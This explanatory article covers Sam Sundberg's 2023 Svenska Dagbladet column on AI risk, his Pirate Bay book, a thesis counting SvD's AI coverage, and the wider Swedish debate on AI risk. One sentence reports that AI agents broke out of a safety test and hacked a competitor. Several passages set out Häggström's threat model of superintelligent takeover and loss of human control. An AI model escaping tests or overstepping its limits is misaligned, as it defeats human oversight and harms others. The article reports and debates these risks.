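# Sam Sundberg's writing on artificial intelligence in Svenska Dagbladet

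## Who Sam Sundberg is and how his newspaper covers AI

Sam Sundberg is a Swedish technology journalist who has written in *Svenska Dagbladet* (SvD), a morning newspaper based in Stockholm. On 2 June 2023 the paper ran his column "AI-företagen bryr sig inte om oss" ("The AI companies don't care about us"). It appeared during a public argument, in Sweden and abroad, over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. A Sam Sundberg also co-wrote *Piraterna* ("The Pirates"), a 2009 book about Swedish file sharing. He is very likely the same person, but this is inferred from the shared name and field, not from a published biography. The column does not establish what post he held at SvD, since newspapers also publish columns by freelancers.

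### *Piraterna*

The book came out while its subject was in the news. The Pirate Bay was a website that people used to find films, music and games to download, mostly in breach of copyright, and in February 2009 four men went on trial in Stockholm for their part in it. *Med vind i seglen* ("With the wind in their sails"), Sandberg and Johanson's study of how the press covered the trial, explains that the site stored none of the films or songs itself but kept track of which computers held which files. It relied on BitTorrent, a technique in which a downloader fetches pieces of a file from many other people's computers at once and passes on the pieces already received. The more people want a file, the more sources it has.

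Gottfrid Svartholm Warg started the site as a hobby project in November 2003, on a server in a basement in Mexico City. Swedish police seized the servers in 2006, but friends and sympathisers had the site running again three days later. At the trial, record, film and game companies claimed about 117 million kronor in lost sales. The main legal question was whether people who only point to files can be held responsible for what others do with them. The defence compared this to blaming a carmaker for speeding drivers. The prosecution replied that the whole purpose of the site was to make infringement easier. On 17 April 2009 the court sentenced each of the four to a year in prison and awarded 30 million kronor in damages. An appeal court later shortened three of the sentences and raised the damages to 46 million.

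Anders Rydell, Sundberg's co-author on *Piraterna*, is a journalist and editor who has been head of culture at a large Swedish media group. He is better known abroad for *The Looters* and *The Book Thieves*, which are about the plunder of culture during the Second World War. The first edition of *Piraterna* was subtitled "the Swedish file sharers who plundered Hollywood". In it, Sundberg and Rydell call The Pirate Bay the most important hub of the global file-sharing community. Sandberg and Johanson, who thought the press had been too kind to the site, accept that description without reservation.

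The publisher Ordfront released an extended paperback in January 2010 with a more restrained subtitle, "The story of The Pirate Bay, the Pirate Party and Piratbyrån". The Pirate Party opposed existing copyright law and had stood in the 2006 general election. Piratbyrån ("the Pirate Bureau") was a group of activists who publicly argued for free copying. Open Library's catalogue record for *Piraterna* (2010) lists twenty short chapters. The early ones go back to Sweden's years as an "IT country" and to Napster, the music-sharing service that closed in 2001. A middle chapter, "Tiamo meets anakata", is named after the online names of two of the site's founders. Chapters towards the end cover the threat to Hollywood, "the copyright society" and "the free-of-charge society".

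The book seems to begin with the history, told through the people who made it, and then move to what file sharing was doing to an industry and to the law. It also has a list of sources and a glossary, presumably for readers who had never used the technology. It is harder to tell from an outline what the authors thought of copying, since the chapter title "Pirate copying is good!" could be their own opinion or a slogan they are reporting.

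### What kind of text a column is

Swedish newspapers separate news from opinion and divide opinion by who writes it. In a news report, a journalist describes what happened and who said what, without giving personal views. The leader page (*ledare*) contains the political opinion of the paper's editorial writers. The debate page (*debatt*) is for outside contributors, such as researchers, politicians or company heads. A column (*krönika*) is a signed text in which a journalist argues their own view.

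Sandberg and Johanson write that opinion material does not have to be objective in the way news does. They examined 84 articles about the Pirate Bay trial in four large Swedish papers, not including SvD, and found a favourable picture of the site in a quarter of the news reports and 40 percent of the opinion texts.

SvD labels leader and debate articles in its online headlines. Kristiine Raamat's *Täckning av artificiell intelligens i svenska medier* (2024), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, lists many of the paper's AI articles in its references. In that list, texts from the leader page carry the tag "SvD Ledare" and texts from the debate page "SvD Debatt". Sundberg's piece carries only his name, so it expresses his own view rather than the newspaper's. Even the leader page published conflicting views on AI. In April 2023 it ran one text that dismissed the alarm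 over AI and another that warned of possible catastrophe.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The alarm concerned generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code. The American company OpenAI had been building such systems for years. According to a sample chapter from the Swedish publisher Fri Tanke (2023), OpenAI released improved versions of its GPT-3 model during 2022 with little fuss, but drew far more public attention that November, when it opened ChatGPT to everyone. More than a million people signed up within a week.

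Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, known as the pause letter, asking such companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk signed it, and headlines in Sweden and elsewhere named him.

A second text, the one-sentence extinction statement, followed at the end of May, days before Sundberg's column. It calls for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the journalist Lovely, hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent people signed it. The first signatories listed were Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month, and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of the methods behind today's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,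 and the heads of other leading AI laboratories were listed after them.

The letter and the statement appeared within about ten weeks of each other, and both warned about advanced AI. The statement was probably easier for company heads to sign because it named a danger without proposing a response, whereas the letter called for a specific action with a time limit.

This danger is usually called existential risk from AI, and it includes both extinction and a permanent loss of human control. Hinton and Bengio discussed the loss of control in a policy paper that October. Other senior researchers disagreed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, also expected AI to reach human level, but he argued against Bengio in a public debate on whether it could wipe out humanity.

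### A count of SvD's AI articles

Raamat set out to describe how SvD covered AI. SvD suited the purpose because an earlier thesis by Axel Allen had found that it wrote more about AI than any other Swedish newspaper between 2010 and 2018. It is also Sweden's second-biggest morning newspaper by revenue, with readers mainly in the cities.

Raamat collected articles from the "Artificial intelligence" section of SvD's website, covering the period from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 12 February 2024. Raamat gives the total as 202 in one place and 210 in another. After reading them, Raamat dropped those that did not deal directly with AI or its effects: profiles of company bosses, reports on company results, presentations of new products, book reviews, and accounts of one person's experience with a program. That left 153 articles, which Raamat coded by subject, type of text, who was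 interviewed, whether they concerned Sweden or other countries, and whether they contained signs of "techno-optimism" or "techno-pessimism". The articles were split almost evenly between domestic and foreign matters.

Coverage peaked in the spring of 2023, but at a low level, with 14 articles in May and 13 each in February, April and July. February came before the pause letter, so the letter can hardly explain the volume. It does seem to have shifted coverage toward regulation. Raamat found one article on regulation in December 2022 and one in February 2023, then eight between April and mid-May. The articles also became more one-sided. Of ten on business and the economy between late March and June, seven were entirely optimistic or entirely pessimistic. Raamat saw a similar pattern in late November, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

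Raamat's definition of opinion covers leaders, columns, debate articles, comments, essays and argumentative texts. These add up to 48 of the 153 articles, or 31 percent. Columns were the largest group, with 15, and only five were leaders. Raamat puts the share of opinion texts at about 48 percent, which looks too high because it counts everything except news reports and unclassified articles, and so includes 14 interviews and 11 analyses.

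Journalists interviewed people from outside the paper in 79 of the articles. Business people appeared in 27 of these, researchers in 22, educators in 11, public officials in ten and politicians in five. Raamat notes that the business people mostly came from firms developing AI, and that they had products to sell. The tone reflects this, as 21 of the 26 articles about large technology companies' plans and products had optimistic elements, and ten had only optimistic ones. The count of sources excludes columnists because it covers only people whom a journalist interviewed.

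The balance of optimism and pessimism varied considerably by topic. These are Raamat's counts for the ten largest topics. An article could belong to several topics and could be both optimistic and pessimistic.

| Topic | Articles | With optimism | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and entertainment | 42 | 26 | 31 |
| Business and economy | 38 | 30 | 22 |
| Technology | 36 | 31 | 23 |
| Regulation | 25 | 17 | 19 |
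| Jobs | 21 | 14 | 20 |
| Ethics | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Science | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Politics | 17 | 11 | 12 |
| Crime | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Education | 14 | 10 | 8 |

Culture was the most common topic. Much of that coverage was about writers, actors and artists who feared for their work or had found a use for the new tools. The environment was a small topic, with six articles, five of which contained optimism. SvD has also covered the environmental drawbacks. It interviewed Anna Furberg, a researcher at the Stockholm research centre Digital Futures, about AI's environmental impact and American resistance to new data centres, according to the centre.

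Raamat's table counts an article as optimistic if its author or an interviewee expected AI to improve people's lives, and as pessimistic if they feared harm. Automation might count as optimism when an employer described the savings and as pessimism when a worker described the lost job. The table records only whether an article showed optimism or pessimism, not how strongly. One of Raamat's examples of pessimism is an entrepreneur's complaint that existing AI services "hallucinate like crazy", meaning that they make things up. An article with that remark would add as much to the pessimism total as one predicting the end of humanity, so the table doesn't show how much SvD wrote about existential risk.

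Raamat also coded the articles alone. Raamat tried the scheme on the first twelve articles and discussed the result with a supervisor, but reports no check of whether a second reader would have coded the articles in the same way. Some percentages in the running text disagree with those in the tables (technology is 27 percent in one and 24 in the other). The broad findings still hold, because the gap between 27 articles with business people and five with politicians is too wide to be a coding error. But coding errors could explain a difference of three or four articles between optimism and pessimism.

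Raamat names two further limits, the single newspaper and the fixed period, which rule out conclusions about the Swedish press as a whole. The reference list may also miss some of an individual writer's articles, because it contains the articles Raamat cites, not necessarily all 153 in the sample, let alone those that Raamat removed or that SvD never filed under the AI heading. Sundberg's only entry is the column of 2 June 2023, but he may have written more about AI in those fifteen months.

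## What Sundberg has written about AI and the companies that build it

"AI-företagen bryr sig inte om oss" is the only text by Sundberg on AI found so far. Little of it is on record beyond the headline and a one-sentence paraphrase in the Tartu thesis on SvD's AI coverage, according to which Sundberg wrote that AI may threaten humanity and that the risk of humanity's destruction should be a priority comparable to nuclear war and pandemics.

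The extinction statement, published only days earlier, makes the same comparison, so Sundberg was almost certainly quoting or paraphrasing it. It is harder to tell whether he agreed with it.

The thesis does not help much on that point, because it sometimes attributes a claim to the journalist who wrote the article when an interviewee probably made it. For instance, it cites a reporter for the view that AI is the greatest positive change in education, but in the article's headline, an expert rejoices at the death of homework. The same mistake could make a columnist who quoted the extinction statement to criticise its signatories look like a supporter.

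The thesis also discusses the column alongside articles critical of the pause letter, directly after one by Björn Jeffery, who doubted that a halt would work unless China and Russia joined. But the letter was two months old when the column appeared, and the paraphrase matches the statement, so the statement more likely prompted the column. The thesis seems to treat the letter and the statement as one text.

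Even if Sundberg endorsed the statement, that would not show how dangerous he thought AI was, because people signed it with different fears. Schneier (2023), an American security expert who signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published the day before Sundberg's column, that people would see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. Schneier still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. At the end of the post, Schneier resolved to stop signing group statements.

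The headline is about the companies' attitude, which is separate from how dangerous the technology is. A person could believe that AI might wipe out humanity and that the people building it are sincerely worried, or that the companies are indifferent and the talk of extinction is exaggerated. The column's web address has "humanity" where the headline has "us", so "us" presumably means people in general. The headline doesn't name a company. OpenAI is an obvious guess, since Sam Altman had just signed the statement. Editors often write newspaper headlines, so the wording may not be Sundberg's.

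The only recommendation in the paraphrase is to make the risk a priority. The paraphrase mentions no law, regulator or halt to training, so it doesn't indicate whether Sundberg supported the pause letter or wanted stricter regulation.

We can't judge from the companies' later conduct whether the headline was fair. A company might delay a risky model because it cares about the public or because it fears lawsuits, and without Sundberg's reasons we can't know what he would have accepted as a sign of care. There is also no later text to show whether he has changed his mind since June 2023.

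## The Swedish dispute over AI risk in which he wrote

SvD's readers had already seen most sides of the argument when Sundberg's column appeared. On 2 April 2023, within days of the pause letter, the paper published two opinion texts about it. On the leader page, Joakim Wernberg rejected the criticism of AI almost point by point. According to Raamat's summary, he expected well-paid new jobs to outnumber the automated ones, and thought technological progress would protect civilisation through economic growth rather than take it out of human control. The growth argument seems incomplete, because growth does little to protect civilisation if the technology driving it is the danger. If the line about humanity's destruction was Sundberg's own opinion, he and Wernberg disagreed on this point.

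Lisa Irenius's column of the same day was headlined "Elon Musks varning möts av misstro" ("Elon Musk's warning meets with distrust"). Its web address includes "luddig men bra", roughly "woolly but good", so Irenius probably welcomed the warning but found it vague. Raamat read the column as optimistic about AI but not opposed to regulation.

Opinion was just as divided elsewhere. FUF, a Swedish global development association, collected that April's headlines on the subject, several of them from the tabloid *Aftonbladet*. An *Aftonbladet* leader writer thought Musk was right. Mathias Sundin, a former Liberal member of parliament who chairs a foundation called the Warp Institute, dismissed the threat of an AI apocalypse as pure fantasy. Olle Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, thought a pause was necessary to avoid one.

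Sundin's article on SvD's debate page on 5 July was headlined "Vi behöver inte någon AI-paus" ("We don't need an AI pause"). On 9 July, the web consultant Per Axbom argued on the same page that regulation was necessary. According to Raamat, Axbom's examples were racism scandals over facial recognition, the use of artists' work without permission, and hundreds of accidents, some fatal, involving Teslas with self-driving systems. These harms had already happened, so his case did not depend on forecasts about superhuman machines.

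### What Tegmark said on the radio

Max Tegmark, a Swedish physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had initiated the pause letter. On 1 August 2023 he was the guest on *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio programme in which one person talks about their life and ideas. Tegmark told listeners that the AI that people were trying to build would probably annihilate humanity "pretty soon".

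The same day, SvD published a column by Alexander Dominici asking what the broadcaster had been thinking. Raamat describes it as an attack on Tegmark's credibility, and its web address describes the programme as advertising conspiracy theories. Olsson (2023), in *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, was friendlier but also unconvinced. He wrote that the media had mostly met the pause letter with ridicule, and leaned towards the view of the American investor Marc Andreessen, who considers the doomsday scenarios baseless. Olsson admitted that this might be confirmation bias.

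The position of Inga Strümke, a Norwegian AI researcher, is less clear. On 7 June, five days after Sundberg's column, SvD published an interview in which she compared AI development to building the atomic bomb, but with no one steering. On 30 November the paper reported that she thought Tegmark brilliant but wrong in his focus. Given her earlier comparison, she can hardly have meant that AI was harmless, and presumably disagreed with him about which dangers deserved attention.

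In March 2024, Sundin returned to the radio talk in *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, an article for the Australian online magazine Quillette. He quoted the line about annihilation and wrote that Tegmark had offered no caveats, "just the promise of certain doom".

In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, Häggström (2024) accepted the quotation and the translation but rejected the comment. Tegmark had said "antagligen", which means "probably". Less than half a minute later he asked what people could do to change direction, then compared humanity to a child about to cycle over a precipice despite repeated warnings. Near the end of the programme he described what a superintelligence under human control might achieve, including cures for all diseases and an end to poverty. He was therefore not against building superintelligence, as long as people could keep control of it.

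Häggström is right that "certain doom" misstates the talk, which warned about the present course. Such a warning makes sense only if the course can change. But the talk itself was alarming. "Probably" and "pretty soon" make a much stronger claim than the ten percent risk that Tegmark had cited that spring from a survey of AI researchers. Häggström also accused Sundin of lying, which is harder to establish than a misleading summary.

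### Häggström's case that AI could end humanity

Häggström signed the pause letter, but he went further in a 2023 interview for the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal's *AI*, where he supported an indefinite international ban on this kind of AI research, with rules as strict as those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Häggström (2025), in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is the most fateful question facing humanity"), a lecture given in Lund, set out the reasoning, starting with programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured how long the software tasks that AI could complete would take a human expert. That time had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If that continues, AI will at some point be as good at developing AI as the best human researchers. A company could then run hundreds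 of thousands of copies at once, and progress might accelerate so much that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in all relevant abilities, arrives within months.

What happens next depends on the machines' goals. Researchers call the problem of giving AI goals that are compatible with human welfare "AI alignment", and Häggström sees no convincing plan for solving it. He argues that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a superintelligence might understand human values without sharing them.

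An AI would not have to hate people to harm them, either. Häggström quotes the American alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. Häggström himself compares this to how humans treat pigs and chickens badly in factory farms without bearing them ill will.

The lecture also describes a slower way for people to lose control. After the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which human players could consult a program. For years a person with a machine could beat a machine alone. By the late 2010s the human contributed almost nothing, and interest in this form of chess collapsed. Häggström expects competition to remove people from decisions in business and government in much the same way, until they no longer govern society.

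One of his critics is Moa Johansson, a researcher in data science and AI at Chalmers who co-wrote an article accusing him of scaremongering. Johansson told GU Journal that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence and that making a neural network larger does not guarantee superintelligence. She wanted people to worry about fake information, fraud, political influence campaigns and energy use. Like Häggström, she wanted legislation, but she did not want a ban.

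When people say that a language model only predicts the next word or multiplies matrices, Häggström usually replies that Einstein's brain consisted of completely stupid particles, so by the same logic Einstein could not have been intelligent. This is a good answer to the claim that simple parts cannot produce intelligence, but it doesn't address Johansson's point about whether scaling current methods will produce it. Events since 2023 have favoured Häggström on that question, because AI now writes a large share of the code at the companies that develop it.

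The argument about goals is less secure. If intelligence and goals are independent, a superintelligence could have disastrous goals, but how likely that is depends on what training produces. Häggström answers that nobody knows how to ensure a good result, which is a strong reason for caution but a weaker one for expecting extinction.

### Why distrust of the companies fits both camps

On 19 June 2023, two and a half weeks after Sundberg's column, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt*, a summary of an article by Adam Wickberg. Wickberg argued that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. He described this image as part of a technology hype in which OpenAI's Sam Altman was promising unprecedented prosperity and growth. Presumably the two are connected because a product said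 to be powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds very valuable.

Sundberg's headline would suit Wickberg and Häggström equally well. Critics who think superintelligence is a myth can accuse the companies of using it to sell products and distract from the harm they already do, while those who think it is coming can accuse them of gambling with everyone's lives to get there first.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discovered that the people working on AI ethics and those working on AI safety "despise each other". Häggström explains the hostility in a later essay, *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, published in the Swedish magazine *Opulens* in mid-2026. One camp thinks AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough, since it makes things up and judges loan or job applicants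 unfairly. The other, to which Häggström belongs, fears that it is becoming too intelligent. Both sharply criticise the AI companies and want far-reaching regulation. Häggström once hoped for an alliance but now doubts that it is realistic, and blames the first camp for playing down what AI can do.

The same essay challenges the technology columnist Björn Jeffery, who had dismissed a warning from Anthropic in June 2026 as that day's false alarm. Häggström concedes that Anthropic may have commercial reasons for its warnings, but he thinks this makes no difference because many independent researchers, including Nobel laureates, have reached the same conclusion.

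This is the right way to answer a suspicion about motives, and it also works against Wickberg's thesis. A warning may be true even if a company profits from it. Optimists such as Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, also have money at stake. But the reply depends on how independent the other experts are. Häggström describes the belief as widespread in California's AI circles, where people read and talk to one another, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

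### Who writes about AI in the opinion pages

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked who was leading this debate. They expected academics and people from industry to be ahead of politicians, which would be a change in Sweden, where political parties have traditionally shaped public opinion. They searched a newspaper archive for debate and opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023, and found 318, of which only 74 were really about AI.

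Three native Swedish speakers with doctorates, in economics, computer science and political science, divided these articles among themselves. They removed the writers' names, summarised each text in a sentence and decided whether risk was part of its central argument. They called a risk "short-term" if it was a concrete problem here and now, and "long-term" if it was a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence.

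Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. People from companies and universities co-wrote the other four. Short-term risk was central to 31 articles and long-term risk to 11, none of them by politicians or non-governmental organisations. Computer scientists wrote about short-term risk but never about long-term risk. Economists, philosophers and one mathematician, presumably Häggström, wrote most of the articles on long-term risk. The mathematician wrote four of them.

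Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite outside party politics sets the agenda, and that the debate has become more concerned with risk, mainly short-term risk, since ChatGPT. The first finding is convincing as a description of who writes, and Raamat also found few politicians when counting interviewees. But setting an agenda takes more than writing articles, and the study did not measure whether voters or politicians followed the academics' lead.

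The evidence for the second finding is weaker. The researchers plotted running totals, which show that articles about risk became more numerous in 2023 but do not clearly show that their share grew. Each coder also read different texts, so no one could check whether two coders would classify the same article alike. Johansson, one of the researchers, had co-written two of the articles and left others to code them. If the classification is roughly right, few texts in the Swedish opinion pages of 2023 treated human extinction as a priority.

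### The dispute in 2026

Häggström's position has changed little, but he now considers the matter more urgent. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström 2026), the English version of a January essay in *Opulens*, calls on legislators to intervene against the leading companies. It also addresses people who accept the danger but think nobody can stop it. Adam Cwejman, the political editor of *Göteborgs-Posten*, had told Häggström that the die was cast. Häggström replied that superintelligence does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to build it. In February *Opulens* printed a reply by the author Patrik Stigsson, who did not agree that the race must be curbed.

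Anders Sandberg takes almost the opposite view to Wickberg's in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay that the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) published on 16 November 2026. He writes that politicians and financiers assume nobody means what they say, so they look for a hidden purpose when the head of a company calls its own product dangerous. Sandberg thinks the company heads are sincere and that Swedish decision-makers should plan accordingly.

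The essay's main subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Sandberg cites Anthropic's figures that AI led about one percent of the company's research projects in January 2026 and 26 percent in August, but warns that more code does not necessarily mean better results. The danger he describes is that one developer pulls far ahead of the rest. Companies and states that believe they must win have a reason to cut corners on safety. Sandberg adds that AI need not be superintelligent to do serious damage, because terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states already use it.

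Fredrik Heintz, professor of computer science at Linköping University, is calmer. Söderlund (2026), in *Svensk professor om AI-risken* ("Swedish professor on the AI risk"), reported in September that Heintz considered the risk low but would not rule it out. He said this after AI agents had broken out of a safety test and hacked a competitor, and OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. Heintz was more worried that some models behave unpredictably and that too few outsiders can examine them. Häggström would want much more than outside scrutiny, but the two might disagree less than "low" suggests, because even a low probability of extinction could justify costly precautions.

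Söderlund's article also links to a report that AI shares plunged when the company heads called for a slowdown. That is some evidence against the idea that talk of danger is good for business, although one fall in share prices is not conclusive.

Häggström hopes that public concern will push governments to act. According to the think tank Futurion, many Swedes see AI more often as a threat than as a solution, but few mention it unprompted as an everyday worry. They expect it to worsen crime, unemployment, disinformation and distrust of democracy. Health care is the only area where they see more opportunity than risk.
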